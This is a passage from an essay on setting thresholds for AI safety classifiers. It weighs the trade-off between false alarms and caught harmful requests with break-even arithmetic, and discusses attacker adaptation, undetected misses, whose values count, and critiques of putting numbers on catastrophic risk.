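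The break-even points change as attackers adapt. Suppose harmful requests become ten times as common and the filters still catch the same shares of them. The first two break-even points fall to about 11 and 1,000, so someone with an exchange rate of 5,000 should switch from filter A to filter B. The person's values haven't changed, so the developer only has to redo the arithmetic. The problem is harder if attackers learn to evade filter B. If it caught 91 of the original 100 harmful requests instead of 99, each catch beyond filter A's would bring 90,000 more false alarms. Developers can repeat the calculation with fresh attacks, but the result may not stay valid for long.

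Poor calibration is hard to detect at such low risks, but a developer can compare cut-offs without interpreting any score as a probability. The comparison between filters A and B uses only the number of harmful and harmless requests that each one flags. The developer can treat every possible cut-off as a separate filter and calculate the break-even point between neighbouring cut-offs in the same way.

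Missed cases are a more serious problem, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, while nobody may ever connect an attack with the chatbot that helped. Jackson and colleagues report that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it. Suppose both filters missed another 100 harmful requests. The choice between no filter, filter A and filter B would stay the same, since it depends only on what the filters flag. But blocking everything would stop 101 more harmful requests than filter B, and the break-even point for blocking everything would fall from 9.9 million to about 98,000.

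Undiscovered misses therefore matter less for choosing a filter than for deciding whether to offer the service. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests would help somewhat, but by the rule of three, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 without finding a harmful one to conclude that fewer than one in 100,000 is harmful. This also assumes that they would recognise every harmful request.

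A classifier's false alarms and misses harm different people, whereas a man considering a biopsy faces both the harm of a needless procedure and the harm of a missed cancer. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies as the most responsible for addressing them. A developer loses customers when it blocks too much but may bear little of the harm from an attack, so its ratio shouldn't be the only one considered. Researchers can question users, the wider public and security specialists separately and publish each group's range of ratios. If the groups prefer different filters, someone with the authority to do so must choose between them.

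Finally, one catch may be worth far more than another. Suppose 99 of the 100 harmful requests are worth 100 false alarms each and one is worth 10 million. The average is about 100,000, which favours filter B. But if the nine extra requests that filter B catches are all minor, they are worth only 900 false alarms, and catching them adds 90,000. Using a separate ratio for each class of harm would solve much of this problem, as would testing each filter on the most dangerous requests. Some of the problem will remain, though, because nobody can know which request within a class would have led to a disaster.

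### Should anyone put a number on a catastrophe?

Some people reject such ratios on principle. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn from the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, of prohibiting certain risks as intolerable instead of managing them. Sunstein agrees that this may be right in some contexts, such as the prohibition of torture, and that lives, dignity and money are different kinds of good. But he replies that governments spend a particular amount on protecting each of them whether or not they admit to making a trade-off.

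Likewise, a developer that chooses filter B over the other options acts as if a catch were worth between 10,000 and 9.9 million false alarms, even if it refuses to discuss ratios. A ban on knowingly helping to make a chemical weapon can't determine how suspicious a request must be before the classifier blocks it. If no miss is tolerable, the developer has to withhold the capability altogether, since any filter that lets requests through may let a harmful one through.

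This reply shows that developers can't avoid a trade-off, but not that a number will help them choose better. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that it will. Agencies turn to breakeven analysis when they can't estimate a risk, and he thinks it may be too optimistic to still expect them to find reliable upper and lower limits for it. He lists disasters that officials failed to anticipate, including the use of passenger jets as weapons and a tsunami that caused nuclear meltdowns. Groups tend to ignore dissenters, and years without an accident can persuade them that a risk is negligible. A simple calculation may then make them overconfident.

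Farber also warns against deciding only by whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 90% chance that a catch is worth 1,000 false alarms and a 10% chance that it is worth 1 million. The most likely value favours filter A, but the expected value is 100,900, which favours filter B. Asking experts only for their best guess would lead to the wrong filter. The four-part questions in the ransomware study are better suited because they also ask for the highest plausible value, provided that experts set it high enough.

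Farber leaves open whether more formal methods or a purely qualitative account would do better. For a classifier, his criticism seems to apply most to a single published ratio. For the hardest cases, Sunstein advises stating the conditions under which a policy would be justified. A developer following this advice could announce that it uses filter B because it considers one catch worth more than 10,000 needless refusals, and publish how many users, members of the public and security specialists agreed.
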